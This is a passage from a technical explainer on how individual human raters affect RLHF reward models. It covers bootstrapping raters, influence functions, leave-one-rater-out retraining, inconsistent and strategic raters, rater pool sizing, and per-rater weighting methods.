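| Estimate her effect with influence functions | Predicted change in the reward model's loss, or in the gap between two scores | Hours |
| Retrain without her | Reward accuracy, response pairs whose order flips, policy behaviour | At least one training run per rater |

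### Resampling whole raters

The usual error bar shows how much a result might change with a different sample of comparisons. To estimate how much it might change with different raters, the developer draws raters at random, with replacement, until the new pool is as large as the original. Each time a rater is drawn, the developer includes all of that rater's comparisons. The developer then recalculates the result, repeats the process about a thousand times, and uses the standard deviation of the results as the error bar.

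In the earlier example with eleven raters, the one who supplied half the comparisons raised the bulleted answer's win rate from 40% to 65%. With 20,000 comparisons, resampling them one by one gives a standard error of about 0.3 points. Resampling the raters gives about 15 points, because the result depends on how often the prolific rater comes up:

| Times the prolific rater appears | Share of redrawn pools | Comparisons won by the bulleted answer |
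|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 40% |
| 1 | 39% | 65% |
| 2 | 19% | 74% |
| 3 or more | 7% | 79% or more |

When a result depends this much on one person, the full spread of results is more informative than the standard deviation. Each rater is also missing from about a third of the redrawn pools, so the developer can roughly estimate her effect without additional runs by comparing the average result with and without her.

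For a trained reward model, resampling only the raters who judged the test set takes little compute, but the resulting error bar doesn't include variation from the choice of training raters. Including it would require retraining the model on every resampled pool of training raters.

### Estimating her effect without retraining

An influence function estimates how a result would change if one training example counted slightly more. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, applied the idea to reward models. The formula for comparison i is

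influenceᵢ = −∇Vᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓᵢ

Here ℓᵢ is the reward model's loss on that comparison, and V is its loss on a small validation set that the developer has chosen. The gradient ∇ℓᵢ gives the rate at which ℓᵢ changes with each of the model's weights. The Hessian, H, describes the curvature of the average training loss, or how sharply that loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values. The product −H⁻¹ · ∇ℓᵢ gives the direction in which the weights would move if the comparison counted for more, and ∇V converts that movement into a change in validation loss. A positive influence means that counting the comparison more heavily would make the model worse on the validation set.

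To estimate a rater's effect, the developer adds up the influence of all her comparisons:

change in V without her ≈ −(1/N) · Σ influenceᵢ, over her comparisons

V can also be something other than a loss, such as the score gap between a bulleted answer and a plain one. In the eleven-rater example, that gap is 0.62. For one of the ten small contributors, the formula predicts that removal would raise the gap by 0.055, and refitting without that person raises it by 0.058. For the prolific rater, the formula predicts a fall of 0.55, which would leave the bulleted answer scoring slightly higher. Refitting without her gives a gap of −0.41, so the plain answer scores clearly higher.

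The formula fails here because it assumes the curvature stays the same, but removing this rater takes away half the data that constrained the scores. Using the curvature of the remaining comparisons gives −0.48, which is much closer. Influence functions are therefore best for screening a large pool and least reliable for the raters who made the most comparisons.

A language model has too many weights for H to be calculated directly. Min and colleagues approximated it and compressed the gradient for each comparison from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. With 100,000 comparisons, the compression took 11.1 hours and the influence calculation took another 92 seconds. An earlier method took 28.8 hours.

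Researchers tested the method on 15,000 of Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, flipping some labels to create a known bias. They flipped 6.56% of the labels in one dataset to favour longer responses, and 4.17% in another to favour responses that flattered or agreed with the user. They then trained reward models based on Llama-3-8B and checked whether the flipped comparisons had high influence scores. The scores ranked a flipped comparison above an unflipped one 80% of the time for length and 71% for flattery, compared with about 60% for other scoring methods.

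The method also found likely errors in the original data. Among the 100 comparisons with the most harmful scores for length, reviewers judged 47 mislabeled, 38 correct and 15 ties. In a random 100, they judged 13 mislabeled. Deleting all 100 of the comparisons with the most harmful scores would still have discarded many good labels.

Whether a rater looks harmful depends on the validation set. The validation set for length contained only pairs in which the chosen response was concise, so a rater who likes long answers would look harmful even if most users agreed with her. Min and colleagues found that as few as 50 validation comparisons were enough to detect the biases, but using a validation set from HelpSteer2 reduced the 80% to 62%. A developer could find raters who differ from the rest of the pool by validating against other raters' comparisons on the same kinds of prompt.

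These experiments scored individual comparisons rather than raters. Adding up the scores for one rater's comparisons might average out the errors in those scores or compound an error they share.

### When two votes change the winner

If the model is small enough, the developer can check such estimates by refitting it without the removed data. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) did this in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* for public leaderboards, which use people's votes to fit a single Bradley-Terry score for each language model. They used a similar approximation to find the votes that most helped keep the leader in first place, then removed those votes and recalculated the scores.

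| Leaderboard | Votes | Votes removed to change the leader | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench (human judges) | 3,355 | 92 | 2.74% |

On Chatbot Arena, removing two votes moved one version of GPT-4 from second place to first, ahead of another version. In both votes, the version that moved up had lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd or 45th. Removing three votes changed the top five. The researchers suggest that MT-bench was less sensitive to removed votes because it used expert judges and carefully designed questions. Rankings that don't depend on human taste can also be fragile. In a similar ranking of basketball teams, removing 17 of 109,892 games changed the top team.

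The researchers chose these votes for their effect, and losing two random votes would almost never matter. Removing one person's votes would also usually have less effect than removing the worst possible set of the same size, because some of that person's votes help the leader and others hurt it. But if removing 1% of the votes can never change the leader, then removing a rater who supplied less than 1% can't change it either. MT-bench was the only one of these leaderboards where the search found no way to change the leader by removing 1% of the votes, although the search can miss a smaller set that would have worked.

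Removing a few votes can change a ranking while barely affecting a trained model. Two nearly tied models can swap places after a tiny change in their scores, even though someone using either would notice no difference. A reward model trained on the same 57,477 votes, minus the two removed, would score almost every response as before. The result therefore does not mean that 0.003% of the data can control how a model behaves. It matters more when a developer uses scores to pick a single winner, such as which of two similar versions to release.

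### Retraining without her

The most direct test of a rater's influence is to retrain the model without that rater's comparisons. The developer also needs a control run that drops the same number of comparisons at random, to account for the smaller training set. Two runs on identical data can also differ, so it is worth repeating each run with several random seeds. Testing five raters with three seeds each would take 15 runs that each leave out one rater, plus 15 controls.

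If one rater judged all the legal questions, removing her also removes all the training data on judging legal answers. Having other raters judge a sample of her pairs, and substituting their choices for hers, would separate the effect of her preferences from the effect of losing that data.

*Drawing the Same Bounding Box Twice?* (2023) describes a similar experiment in image recognition, where annotators draw boxes around objects. The researchers divided the annotators into four groups of one to three people and trained a model without each group in turn. The model did best without the largest group, which had supplied 38% of the boxes. Its average precision was 44.1, compared with 42.4 to 43.1 when they left out another group. They concluded that having precise annotators matters more than having many annotations.

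That conclusion is harder to apply to preferences. A box can be checked against an object's outline, but whether a reply should have bullet points has no correct answer. If accuracy rises after a rater is removed, the reason may only be that the raters who labeled the test set share the tastes of those who remain.

A small change in accuracy can also accompany a large change in the policy's behaviour. Suppose that 5% of the test pairs in the eleven-rater example compare a bulleted answer with an equally good plain one, and that people like the ten smaller contributors judge them. The original reward model scores bulleted answers higher and gets 40% of those pairs right. A model trained without the prolific rater scores plain answers higher and gets 60% right, which raises overall accuracy by one percentage point. With ideal optimisation and β at 0.1, the policy would use bullets in 98% of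 its responses with her data and 0.2% without it.

A developer should therefore also count the test pairs on which the two reward models prefer different responses, and compare that count with the number of pairs on which the preference changes between two seeds. The policy's behaviour is the most informative output, including how long its answers are, how often it uses lists and how often it refuses. If training two policies is too expensive, the developer can draw one set of responses and have each reward model pick the best of every 16.

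Removing raters one at a time can miss a habit that several share. Suppose two raters each supply 30% of the comparisons and pick bullets 90% of the time, while everyone else picks them 40% of the time. Bullets win 70% of comparisons overall and still win 61% after either rater is removed, so neither rater appears decisive. Removing both lowers the figure to 40%. It makes sense to remove the top five raters together as well as separately, and to do the same for each vendor.

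### Whether to remove a few bad raters

A rater with a large effect on the model may just have done most of the work, or be the only person in the pool with a view that many users share, so a large effect doesn't make her a bad rater. Inconsistency seems a better reason to remove someone, because contradictory ratings give the model little to learn. In one dataset, the same person scored an identical reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) give this example in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, where they argue that many raters' answers do not reflect a stable opinion.

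Researchers studied the effects of inconsistency in the dataset from *PluriHarms* (2026), in which 100 people in the United States rated how harmful various prompts were, from 0 to 100. For each person and each theme, such as self-harm or privacy, they divided the variation in the person's ratings within the theme by the variation in random sets of that person's ratings. A ratio near 1 means the person's ratings varied about as much within the theme as across randomly chosen prompts.

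Most people had ratios below 1, and the ratios varied smoothly, with no separate cluster of bad raters. Age, education, politics and psychological measures predicted almost none of the differences. The researchers attributed about 51% of the remaining variation to the theme and only 11% to lasting differences between people. Someone who rates one subject erratically may rate another consistently, so removing that person entirely can discard consistent ratings too.

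Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority harm label on 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average, so keeping only them makes the data stricter.

The reported 18.6% may combine the results of two comparisons. The study's filter splits the raters at the median, so it removes half the pool rather than a few people. The study repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and compared their majority labels with those from the full pool. Using only the consistent half flipped the labels of 17 prompts, and using only the inconsistent half flipped 11. The combined 28 would be about 18.6% of 150 prompts, whereas 17 alone would be 18.6% of about 91. If the percentage combines both halves, filtering out the inconsistent raters flipped closer to 11% of the labels. Some labels would also flip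 between two random halves of the pool, and counting them would provide a useful baseline.

The ratio is also an imperfect measure of inconsistency. Prompts on the same theme can differ in how harmful they are, and a rater who separates mild ones from dangerous ones will have more variation than someone who scores them all 90. Removing people with high ratios could remove some of the most discerning raters.

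Showing raters the same item twice is a fairer test. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person and at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. This would catch people who answer at random, but not someone who misunderstands the instructions the same way every time.

A developer can also give less reliable raters less weight instead of removing them. *RE-PO* (2025) estimates each MultiPref rater's reliability during training. This raised Llama-3-8B's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 39.3% to 44.4%. But a language model judges the responses on that benchmark, so the gain doesn't show that the raters given less weight were wrong. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting by their measure would improve a reward model.

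### Raters who answer strategically

Consistency checks also won't catch a rater who misreports her preferences to influence the model, because she can do so consistently. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem mathematically.

One of their examples has two raters and two responses. Suppose the first rater cares only about brevity and the second only about warmth. Response A scores 0.5 on each quality, while response B scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on warmth. If both raters are honest, A gives them a total benefit of 1 and B gives 0.75, so a method that maximises the total picks A. But if the first rater pretends to dislike warmth as much as she likes brevity, her reported value for A falls to 0. The totals become 0.5 for A and 0.75 for B, so the method picks B. The first rater gains 0.25 and the second loses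 0.5.

Retraining a model without one rater would show how much her answers affected it, but not whether they were honest. A rater who pretended to dislike warm responses could make the same choices as one who really disliked them. A developer therefore can't reliably identify strategic raters by their effect on the model, and may do better to limit how much any rater can gain by misreporting.

Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, a method that never rewards misreporting achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average benefit, where k is the number of raters. The proof uses a classic result about voting, which implies that such a method must either always follow the same rater or always choose between the same two options.

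One proposed compromise gives raters only a small incentive to misreport. It estimates each rater's preferences separately, then takes the median for each quality, with an allowance for uncertainty. The median limits the effect of exaggeration. For example, the median rate of choosing bullets among the eleven raters is 40% whether the prolific rater chooses them 90% or 100% of the time.

The guarantee depends on strong assumptions, including that each rater's preferences are a weighted sum of known qualities and that the policy can adjust each quality independently. It also requires a lot of data from every rater. As the pool grows, one part of the upper limit on the method's error shrinks, but another part grows because each rater's preferences must be estimated. Doubling the number of raters doubles that second part unless each supplies about four times as many comparisons.

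## Choosing how many raters to hire and how much each may label

A developer can limit any one rater's influence before collection starts by hiring more raters and capping how much each may label. Both cost money because every new rater needs training. The right number of raters and the right cap depend mostly on how much raters differ from one another, which the developer can measure in a small pilot.

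### What repeated judgements from one person add

Suppose a developer wants to know how often people prefer the longer of two equally good responses. One choice from each of a hundred raters is better evidence than a hundred choices by one rater, which mostly reflect her own taste. How much this matters depends on the intraclass correlation, r, which is the share of the variation in choices that comes from stable differences between raters.

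Take k raters who each label m comparisons, for a total of n = k × m, and let V be the variance of a single choice. The part that comes from stable differences between raters, rV, averages out over only k people. The rest, (1 − r)V, averages out over all n choices. The variance of the overall average is therefore

V · ( r/k + (1 − r)/n )

If all the choices were independent, the variance would be V divided by their number. Setting the two equal and replacing k with n/m gives the effective sample size, or the number of independent choices that would produce an equally precise average:

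effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) r)

The table applies this to 20,000 comparisons with r = 0.05. The last column gives the standard error of a rate near 50%.

| Raters | Comparisons each | Effective sample size | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 500 | about 770 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 200 | about 1,800 | 1.2 |
| 400 | 50 | about 5,800 | 0.7 |
| 2,000 | 10 | about 13,800 | 0.4 |

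With 40 raters, the effective sample size cannot exceed 40 / 0.05 = 800, because more labels don't reduce the r/k part of the variance. Paying the same 40 people for another 20,000 comparisons would raise the effective sample size from 771 to 785.

Moderate differences between raters are enough to produce an r of 0.05. If the pool picks the longer response half the time on average, individual raters' rates would have a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. Roughly a third of raters would pick it less than 39% or more than 61% of the time.

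The formula assumes that all raters label the same amount. When they don't, the effective number of raters replaces k in the variance, so the ceiling is that number divided by r. WebGPT had 56 raters, but its effective number was between about 6 and 18. At r = 0.05, its ceiling would be between about 120 and 360, compared with 1,120 if all 56 had labeled equally.

The formula also assumes that the raters are a random sample of the people whose preferences matter, that each gets a random selection of comparisons, and that raters' tastes are independent. Their tastes could be correlated if they work for the same vendor. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* gives an example with 1,000 workers in groups of 200 who share working conditions. Even if each worker labels only one comparison, a correlation of 0.1 within the groups cuts the effective sample size to about 48.

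Hiring more raters also doesn't remove a bias they share. In another example from the same paper, raters make a fifth of their judgements under conditions that raise their preference for some kind of response by 15 points. This makes the average 3 points too high, no matter how many raters there are.

The value of r varies between questions about preferences. Raters who differ a lot about length may hardly differ on whether a sum is right. A reward model can still learn about a wide range of subjects from comparisons on 20,000 prompts, even if those comparisons are only as informative about people's taste for length as 770 independent choices. WebGPT's reward model became more accurate with more comparisons, though they all came from the same 56 people.

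### How much raters differ in practice

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* notes that nobody has directly measured the intraclass correlation among RLHF annotators. The closest figures come from *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026). In that study, seven undergraduates from English and psychology departments compared 60 pairs of short stories, each with one story from a reasoning model and one from a model without reasoning training. The researchers estimated how much of the variation in overall preference came from differences between readers and how much from differences between pairs.

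| Models compared | Variance between readers | Variance between pairs | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5 (auto) and GPT-4o | 0.49 | 0 | 0.13 |
| GPT-5 (high) and GPT-4o | 0.58 | 0 | 0.15 |

The last column is the variance between readers divided by the total variance, which includes 3.29 for the random part of a single choice in this type of model. r would be slightly lower if calculated directly from the choices. Readers also judged each pair on five qualities, such as authenticity and empathy. Across these and overall preference, the implied values range from about 0.01 to 0.22. All are very uncertain because seven people are too few to reliably estimate how much readers vary. The paper also reports an intraclass correlation of 0.030, but this measures how similar different readers' votes on the same pair were, so it doesn't belong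 in the formula above.

Each pair of models received 140 votes, 20 from each reader. At r = 0.13, those votes carry about as much information as 40 independent ones. When the researchers resampled only the story pairs, GPT-5 beat GPT-4o in at least 99.9% of resamples. When they also accounted for differences between readers, its lead of 10 to 13 points was not statistically significant.

Fiction is largely a matter of taste, and the readers could not declare a tie, so r may well be lower for ordinary questions to an assistant. A developer can estimate r by giving 40 raters 50 randomly assigned comparisons each and calculating how often each rater picks, say, the longer response. If all raters had the same taste and picked the longer response about half the time, chance alone would give these rates a variance of 0.25 / 50, or 0.005. If the actual variance is 0.017, the remaining 0.012 comes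 from lasting differences between raters, and r is about 0.012 / 0.25, or 0.05. With 40 raters, the standard error of this estimate is about 0.015.

### More items or more raters per item

A developer on a fixed budget also has to decide how many people should judge each pair. This is a separate decision from the size of the pool, since 400 raters could label 20,000 pairs once each or 4,000 pairs five times each. If I is the variance between items, R the variance between raters, and E everything else, then

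variance of the average = I / (number of items) + R / (number of raters) + E / (number of labels)

If the numbers of raters and labels are fixed, adding items shrinks the first term and doesn't change the others. One label per item is therefore best for estimating an average over the whole dataset.

Evidence from machine translation supports this. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024), professional translators produced nearly 140,000 ratings, with three translators rating each document. The researchers simulated smaller studies by sampling these ratings and checked how often two studies ranked the translation systems consistently. For the same total number of ratings, rating each document once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice.

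Having one person rate every system's translation of a document also helped, because a harsh rater then marked them all down. This roughly doubled stability in the English-German data compared with assigning translations without that rule. Preference comparisons already have this advantage, since the same rater sees both responses.

*Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) reports a similar result on datasets of emotions in conversation. Spreading a fixed budget across items did better than concentrating it on fewer items at all 15 budgets tested, and significantly better at 14. A second additional label on an item improved predictions only about a third as much as the first. The paper describes these results as specific to its datasets and methods.

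More raters per item can be better for measuring how much raters disagree on each item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) simulated tests comparing how well two models match human judgements. Tests that measured the average gap between model and human ratings needed at least 25 raters per item to give a significant result, even with 1,000 items. Tests that counted the items on which each model came closer to the human ratings worked better with more items and fewer ratings per item.

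Tests that ignore who gave each rating can also make a result look too certain. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) simulated a model that matched the human raters and a worse copy with 30% of its responses randomly altered. They checked how many human ratings it took to tell the two models apart. In one dataset, 123 people each rated the same 350 conversations for safety. With 5,000 ratings, the p-value for accuracy rose from 0.019 to 0.045 once the researchers accounted for the same people rating many conversations.

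In a second dataset, the same people rated batches of 20 comments for toxicity. When the metric was accuracy, accounting for the batches raised the smallest sufficient budget from 500 to 2,500 ratings. When the metric was the average gap between model and human ratings, the budget rose only to 1,000, but the best number of ratings per comment rose from 9 to 20.

For training a reward model, this suggests collecting one label on most pairs and several on a random sample. Labeling most pairs once covers more prompts, and the repeated labels show how often raters disagree.

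### The case for a small trained pool

The effective sample size takes no account of what it costs to add a rater. If recruiting, training and supervising each rater takes t hours and each label takes c hours, the most precise average for a given budget comes from having each rater label

m = √( (t / c) · (1 − r) / r )

comparisons. The table uses ten-minute comparisons, like WebGPT's, and a budget of 4,000 hours.

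| Hours to train and supervise each rater | r = 0.05 | r = 0.01 | r = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 307 raters, 30 labels each | 205 raters, 69 each | 90 raters, 219 each |
| 40 | 78 raters, 68 each | 61 raters, 154 each | 33 raters, 490 each |

If each rater needs a week of training and trained raters hardly differ, hiring a few dozen people to do hundreds of comparisons each is the best use of the money. Training 400 would cost four times the entire budget.

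The argument is stronger for specialist subjects, because a developer can't afford to train members of the public to be cardiologists. A hundred people who can't follow two explanations of a heart condition may prefer the more confident one, and averaging their choices would only measure that preference more precisely. The short-story researchers chose seven readers with some expertise over a larger untrained crowd because they thought the task required literary judgement. They acknowledge that recruiting all seven from one university may have introduced demographic and cultural biases.

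Training can also help raters interpret the instructions the same way. If one rater thinks "concise" means one sentence and another thinks it means no repetition, their disagreement doesn't show what users want. Riley and colleagues found some evidence that giving most of the work to a few raters can be better when raters share an overall view. This made rankings more stable in their English-Chinese data, while equal shares worked better in their English-German data. The English-Chinese raters agreed more closely on the overall ranking of systems but less on individual documents, so the ranking was much the same whoever did most of the work, and dividing the work added noise. The researchers still recommend equal shares, with clear guidelines and rater training to reduce that noise. They had only six or seven raters per language, so neither result is a strong guide to a larger pool.

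Developers can also talk to a small team. OpenAI asked WebGPT's contractors what shortcuts they had found, and removed an option for flagging questions because it thought the contractors were overusing it. Anthropic kept its selected workers in a shared chat channel. When they reported that one type of model responded more slowly, so they completed fewer tasks per hour, Anthropic raised their pay.

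The main weakness in this case is that a low r among trained raters doesn't mean that people in general agree, because the raters may have learned the developer's view of a good answer. If so, the pool sizes in the table are right for measuring what trained raters prefer, but they don't show how far those preferences differ from users'.

### Variety, effort and pay

In 2022, Anthropic's researchers relied more on variety. They largely let workers decide what counted as helpful or harmful, and they vetted workers by spot-checking their writing rather than their choices. They hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be as worthwhile as a smaller dataset with more checking and filtering. On a sample of comparisons, the workers agreed with the researchers only about 63% of the time, which the researchers called poor. This doesn't show that the approach failed, because a crowd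 can be right on average even when its members often disagree.

Individual tastes cancel out only if many people contribute. At one stage, Anthropic's effective number of raters was at most about 31, so at r = 0.05 its effective sample size was at most about 620. The best argument for a concentrated pool is that its raters can be trained in detail, but Anthropic did not give its raters that training.

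A larger pool also makes it harder to check whether each person is trying. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models a rater who judges some comparisons carefully and guesses at random on the rest. The usual check is to have an expert label a sample of the same comparisons. If careful raters agree with the expert 73% of the time, someone who guesses on a fifth of comparisons would still agree 68.4% of the time. Telling the two apart with a 5% chance of error in each direction would take about 1,060 comparisons.

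Liu and colleagues calculated how many comparisons a much better check would need, one based on exactly how people's preferences were divided on every pair. It still needed 100 to 500 per rater on three of four preference datasets, but far fewer on the fourth, where most preferences were clear. A developer whose raters label 50 comparisons each can't run such a check on any of them.

The researchers propose having raters label some comparisons twice instead. If careful raters repeat their choice 95% of the time, a rater who guesses on a fifth of comparisons repeats it 86% of the time, and about 110 repeats are enough to distinguish that rater from the careful ones. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* recommends 15 to 20 repeats, which would reveal a rater who always guesses but not one who guesses on a fifth of comparisons. Screening raters in advance is unlikely to replace repeats,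 because personal characteristics poorly predicted raters' inconsistency in both PRISM and PluriHarms.

Speed isn't a reliable sign of carelessness either. In the short-story experiment, the fastest reader took a median of 108 seconds per pair and the slowest 418. Removing the fastest reader moved the results by at most 1.9 points, while removing some slower readers moved them by up to 4.1.

Liu and colleagues also compare two ways to pay for quality, a fixed bonus for passing a threshold and pay that rises steadily with the score on the check. Under either scheme, the developer does worse than if it could observe effort directly. Once the number of checks is large, checking four times as many comparisons cuts this loss to about a quarter with steadily rising pay, but only to a little under half with a threshold bonus. These mathematical results assume risk-averse raters who respond rationally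 to the contract, and real raters may behave differently. Paying for consistency could also backfire, because a rater could earn the most by following a simple rule, such as always choosing the longer response, which the reward model would then learn.

### Setting the pool size and the cap

The developer should first decide whose judgement the data should represent. Specialists should judge whether medical advice is correct, but they have no special authority on whether it should use bullet points. If a project needs both judgements, it can have a small trained team judge accuracy and a larger pool of ordinary users judge style.

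The developer next chooses how precisely to measure the preferences that matter, then calculates the pool size from a pilot estimate of r. A standard error of 1.5 points on a rate near 50% requires an effective sample size of about 1,100. At r = 0.05, that takes at least 56 raters if each can label an unlimited number of comparisons, or about 67 if each labels 100. The same calculation applies separately to each language or subject for which the developer wants equally precise results.

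The more comparisons a rater labels, the less each new one adds about general taste. Her first (1 − r) / r comparisons provide half of all the information she could provide, and nine times as many provide 90%. At r = 0.05, these are 19 and 171 comparisons. A cap of 100 to 200 comparisons per rater therefore wastes little money on repeated evidence of one person's taste, though a lower cap is justified if training raters is cheap enough.

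The cap should also limit each rater's share of the data, because a maximum share of 1% guarantees an effective number of raters of at least 100. It should apply separately to choices, prompts and demonstrations, and to each important kind of prompt. Riley and colleagues point out that many platforms, including Mechanical Turk, set no such limit by default, and that imposing one slows collection once fast raters reach it. Reweighting the data during training can reduce a prolific rater's influence, but it can't add the views of people the developer never hired.

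Some comparisons should go to several raters so that the developer can compare their judgements. Having 40 raters all judge the same 100 pairs takes 4,000 labels. Rotating the raters covers far more pairs with about the same number of labels. In the English-German translation data, raters A, B and C judged one batch of documents, B, C and D judged the next, and so on, until the last batch went to G, A and B. With 40 raters and 40 batches of 33 pairs, this design would cover 1,320 pairs with three judgements each. Every rater would share some pairs with four others, and those links would connect the whole pool. The English-Chinese data came from two groups of three raters with no documents in common, so nobody could compare one group's standards directly with the other's.

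The developer should also choose some raters at random before collection starts and keep all their comparisons out of training, for testing. If this reserve consists of the last people to join, the test may measure changes in the instructions or the models instead. Eight reserve raters would be too few for most purposes, because at r = 0.05 their effective sample size can't exceed 160, which gives a standard error of 4 points on a rate near 50%. Forty raters would reduce the error to about 1.8 points.

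Checks during collection can show whether the cap needs to change. It is probably too loose if the average over comparisons differs clearly from the average over raters, if removing the five busiest raters reverses a preference, or if the reward model does noticeably worse on the reserve raters. It may be too tight if raters are still becoming more accurate when they reach it, if they spend more hours in training than labelling, or if nobody completes enough repeats for a useful check.

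In a specialist subject, a few qualified people may supply most of the data. Lowering the cap on how much each may label would reduce their influence, but less qualified raters would have to replace them and the quality of the data would fall. Raising the cap would let the same few people supply even more of it. The developer needs to find more specialists or disclose how few people made the judgements.

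## Training methods that keep raters' preferences apart

A developer can still change how training uses the labels after a dataset is complete. The standard loss does not account for who made each comparison. If the dataset includes codes showing which rater made each comparison, the developer can weight every rater equally, estimate how reliable each one is, or learn each one's preferences separately. Without the codes, the developer can still train a reward model to predict a range of scores for each response instead of a single score.

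### Weighting each rater equally

Equal weighting averages the loss within each rater's comparisons before averaging across raters:

L = −(1/R) · Σᵢ (1/nᵢ) · Σⱼ log σ(r(xᵢⱼ, chosenᵢⱼ) − r(xᵢⱼ, rejectedᵢⱼ))

Here R is the number of raters, nᵢ is the number of comparisons by rater i, and j indexes those comparisons. OpenAI similarly divided the loss for each of InstructGPT's rankings by the number of pairs in that ranking.

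Suppose five raters make 200 comparisons between a bulleted answer and an equally good plain one:

| Rater | Comparisons | Times the bulleted answer won |
|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 96 (80%) |
| B | 40 | 16 (40%) |
| C | 30 | 12 (40%) |
| D | 6 | 3 (50%) |
| E | 4 | 1 (25%) |

The bulleted answer won 128 of the 200 comparisons, or 64%, but its average win rate across the five raters is 47%. Weighting the raters equally therefore turns a preference for bullets into a slight preference for plain text.

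The drawback is more noise, because each of E's comparisons now counts 30 times as much as one of A's. If E had picked the bulleted answer once more, the average would have risen to 52% and the preference would have reversed. D and E made 10 of the 200 comparisons but account for about 85% of the variance that comes from chance in individual choices. A large reward model might also memorise E's four comparisons.

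A compromise is to weight each rater by the effective sample size of her labels, nᵢ / (1 + (nᵢ − 1) r), where nᵢ is the number of comparisons she labeled and r is the intraclass correlation. This counts every comparison equally if raters don't differ at all (r = 0), and every rater equally if each rater always makes the same choice (r = 1). The table uses r = 0.05 for the compromise.

| Weighting | Weight of A | Weight of E | Rate for bullets | Score gap | Standard error (points) |
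|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every comparison equal | 60% | 2% | 64% | +0.58 | 3.1 |
| Compromise | 34% | 7% | 53% | +0.13 | 4.0 |
| Every rater equal | 20% | 20% | 47% | −0.12 | 6.4 |

These standard errors reflect only chance variation in the five raters' choices, not how five other people would have chosen. If all five raters are students, equal weighting gives the average preferences of those five students, and no other weighting can add a pensioner's preferences. Similarly, if one rater judged every legal question, changing her weight doesn't provide a second opinion on legal answers.

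### Estimating reliability

Some raters pay more attention than others. Liu, Shi and Sun describe a common way to allow for this, which multiplies the score gap by a number for each rater:

P(rater i chooses A over B) = σ( cᵢ · (r(x, A) − r(x, B)) )

A rater with c = 1 follows the standard model, and one with c = 0 chooses at random. If the better response leads by 2 points, a rater with c = 1 picks it 88% of the time and one with c = 0.5 picks it 73% of the time. Training estimates the c values together with the scores, so comparisons by a rater with a low c have less effect on the scores. Doubling every c and halving every score would leave the predictions unchanged, so the developer has to fix the scale, for example by setting one rater's c to 1.

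*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) compares this model with the one from *How Humans Help LLMs*, in which a rater guesses on some comparisons. The two differ most on obvious pairs. When one response scores 6 points higher, a rater with c = 0.5 picks it 95% of the time, but a rater who guesses on half the comparisons picks it 75% of the time. The first model suits raters who miss small differences, and the second suits raters who sometimes don't read the responses.

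Under either model, a rater who disagrees with the others can be treated as careless. In the earlier example with eleven raters, the prolific one usually picked bullets, while the other ten more often picked plain answers. Suppose the developer sets her reliability, c, to 1 and doesn't let anyone's fall below 0. The best fit then gives each of the other ten a reliability of 0, so their choices no longer affect the scores, and the score gap in favour of bullets grows from 0.62 to 2.2.

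Real data should be less extreme, because the ten raters would also agree with most people about which answers were wrong or rude, raising their estimated reliability. But each rater's single reliability score would then reflect both accuracy and taste. Liu, Shi and Sun point out that the same person may be reliable on some kinds of prompt and much less so on others. They cite newer methods that let reliability vary with the kind of prompt or the rater's background.

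The survey also describes methods that use estimated reliability to choose who judges the next comparison. Without a cap on each rater's share, these methods could concentrate the data further, since the raters estimated to be most reliable would get more of the work.

Reliability estimates exist only for people who supplied labels. They may also make it harder to represent a missing group later. If a developer adds a few raters from that group, and their preferences differ from everyone else's, the model may treat their choices as errors.

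### Learning a separate preference for each rater

A reward model can instead give different scores for different raters. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) does this with LoRe, a method from Bose and colleagues. It learns a small number of scoring functions, V₁ to V_K, that all raters share, and a set of weights for each rater:

rᵢ(x, y) = wᵢ₁ · V₁(x, y) + wᵢ₂ · V₂(x, y) + … + wᵢ_K · V_K(x, y)

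The personal score rᵢ replaces r in the usual loss, and training adjusts the functions and the weights together. Each rater's weights are at least zero and add up to 1.

Suppose one function rewards brevity and the other rewards detail. A short response scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second, and a long response scores the reverse. With a rater's weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the short response scores 0.6 higher than the long one, but with another rater's weights of 0.3 and 0.7, it scores 0.4 lower. An ordinary reward model would use the same gap for both raters. In practice the functions have no labels such as "brevity", so someone has to work out what they measure.

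*PRISM-X* (2026) describes several alternatives. P-RLHF learns a few artificial tokens for each user, which the language model takes as input along with the prompt. Its training combines a loss that uses the user's identity with one that ignores it. Variational Preference Learning infers a hidden variable for each user instead of relying on user identifiers.

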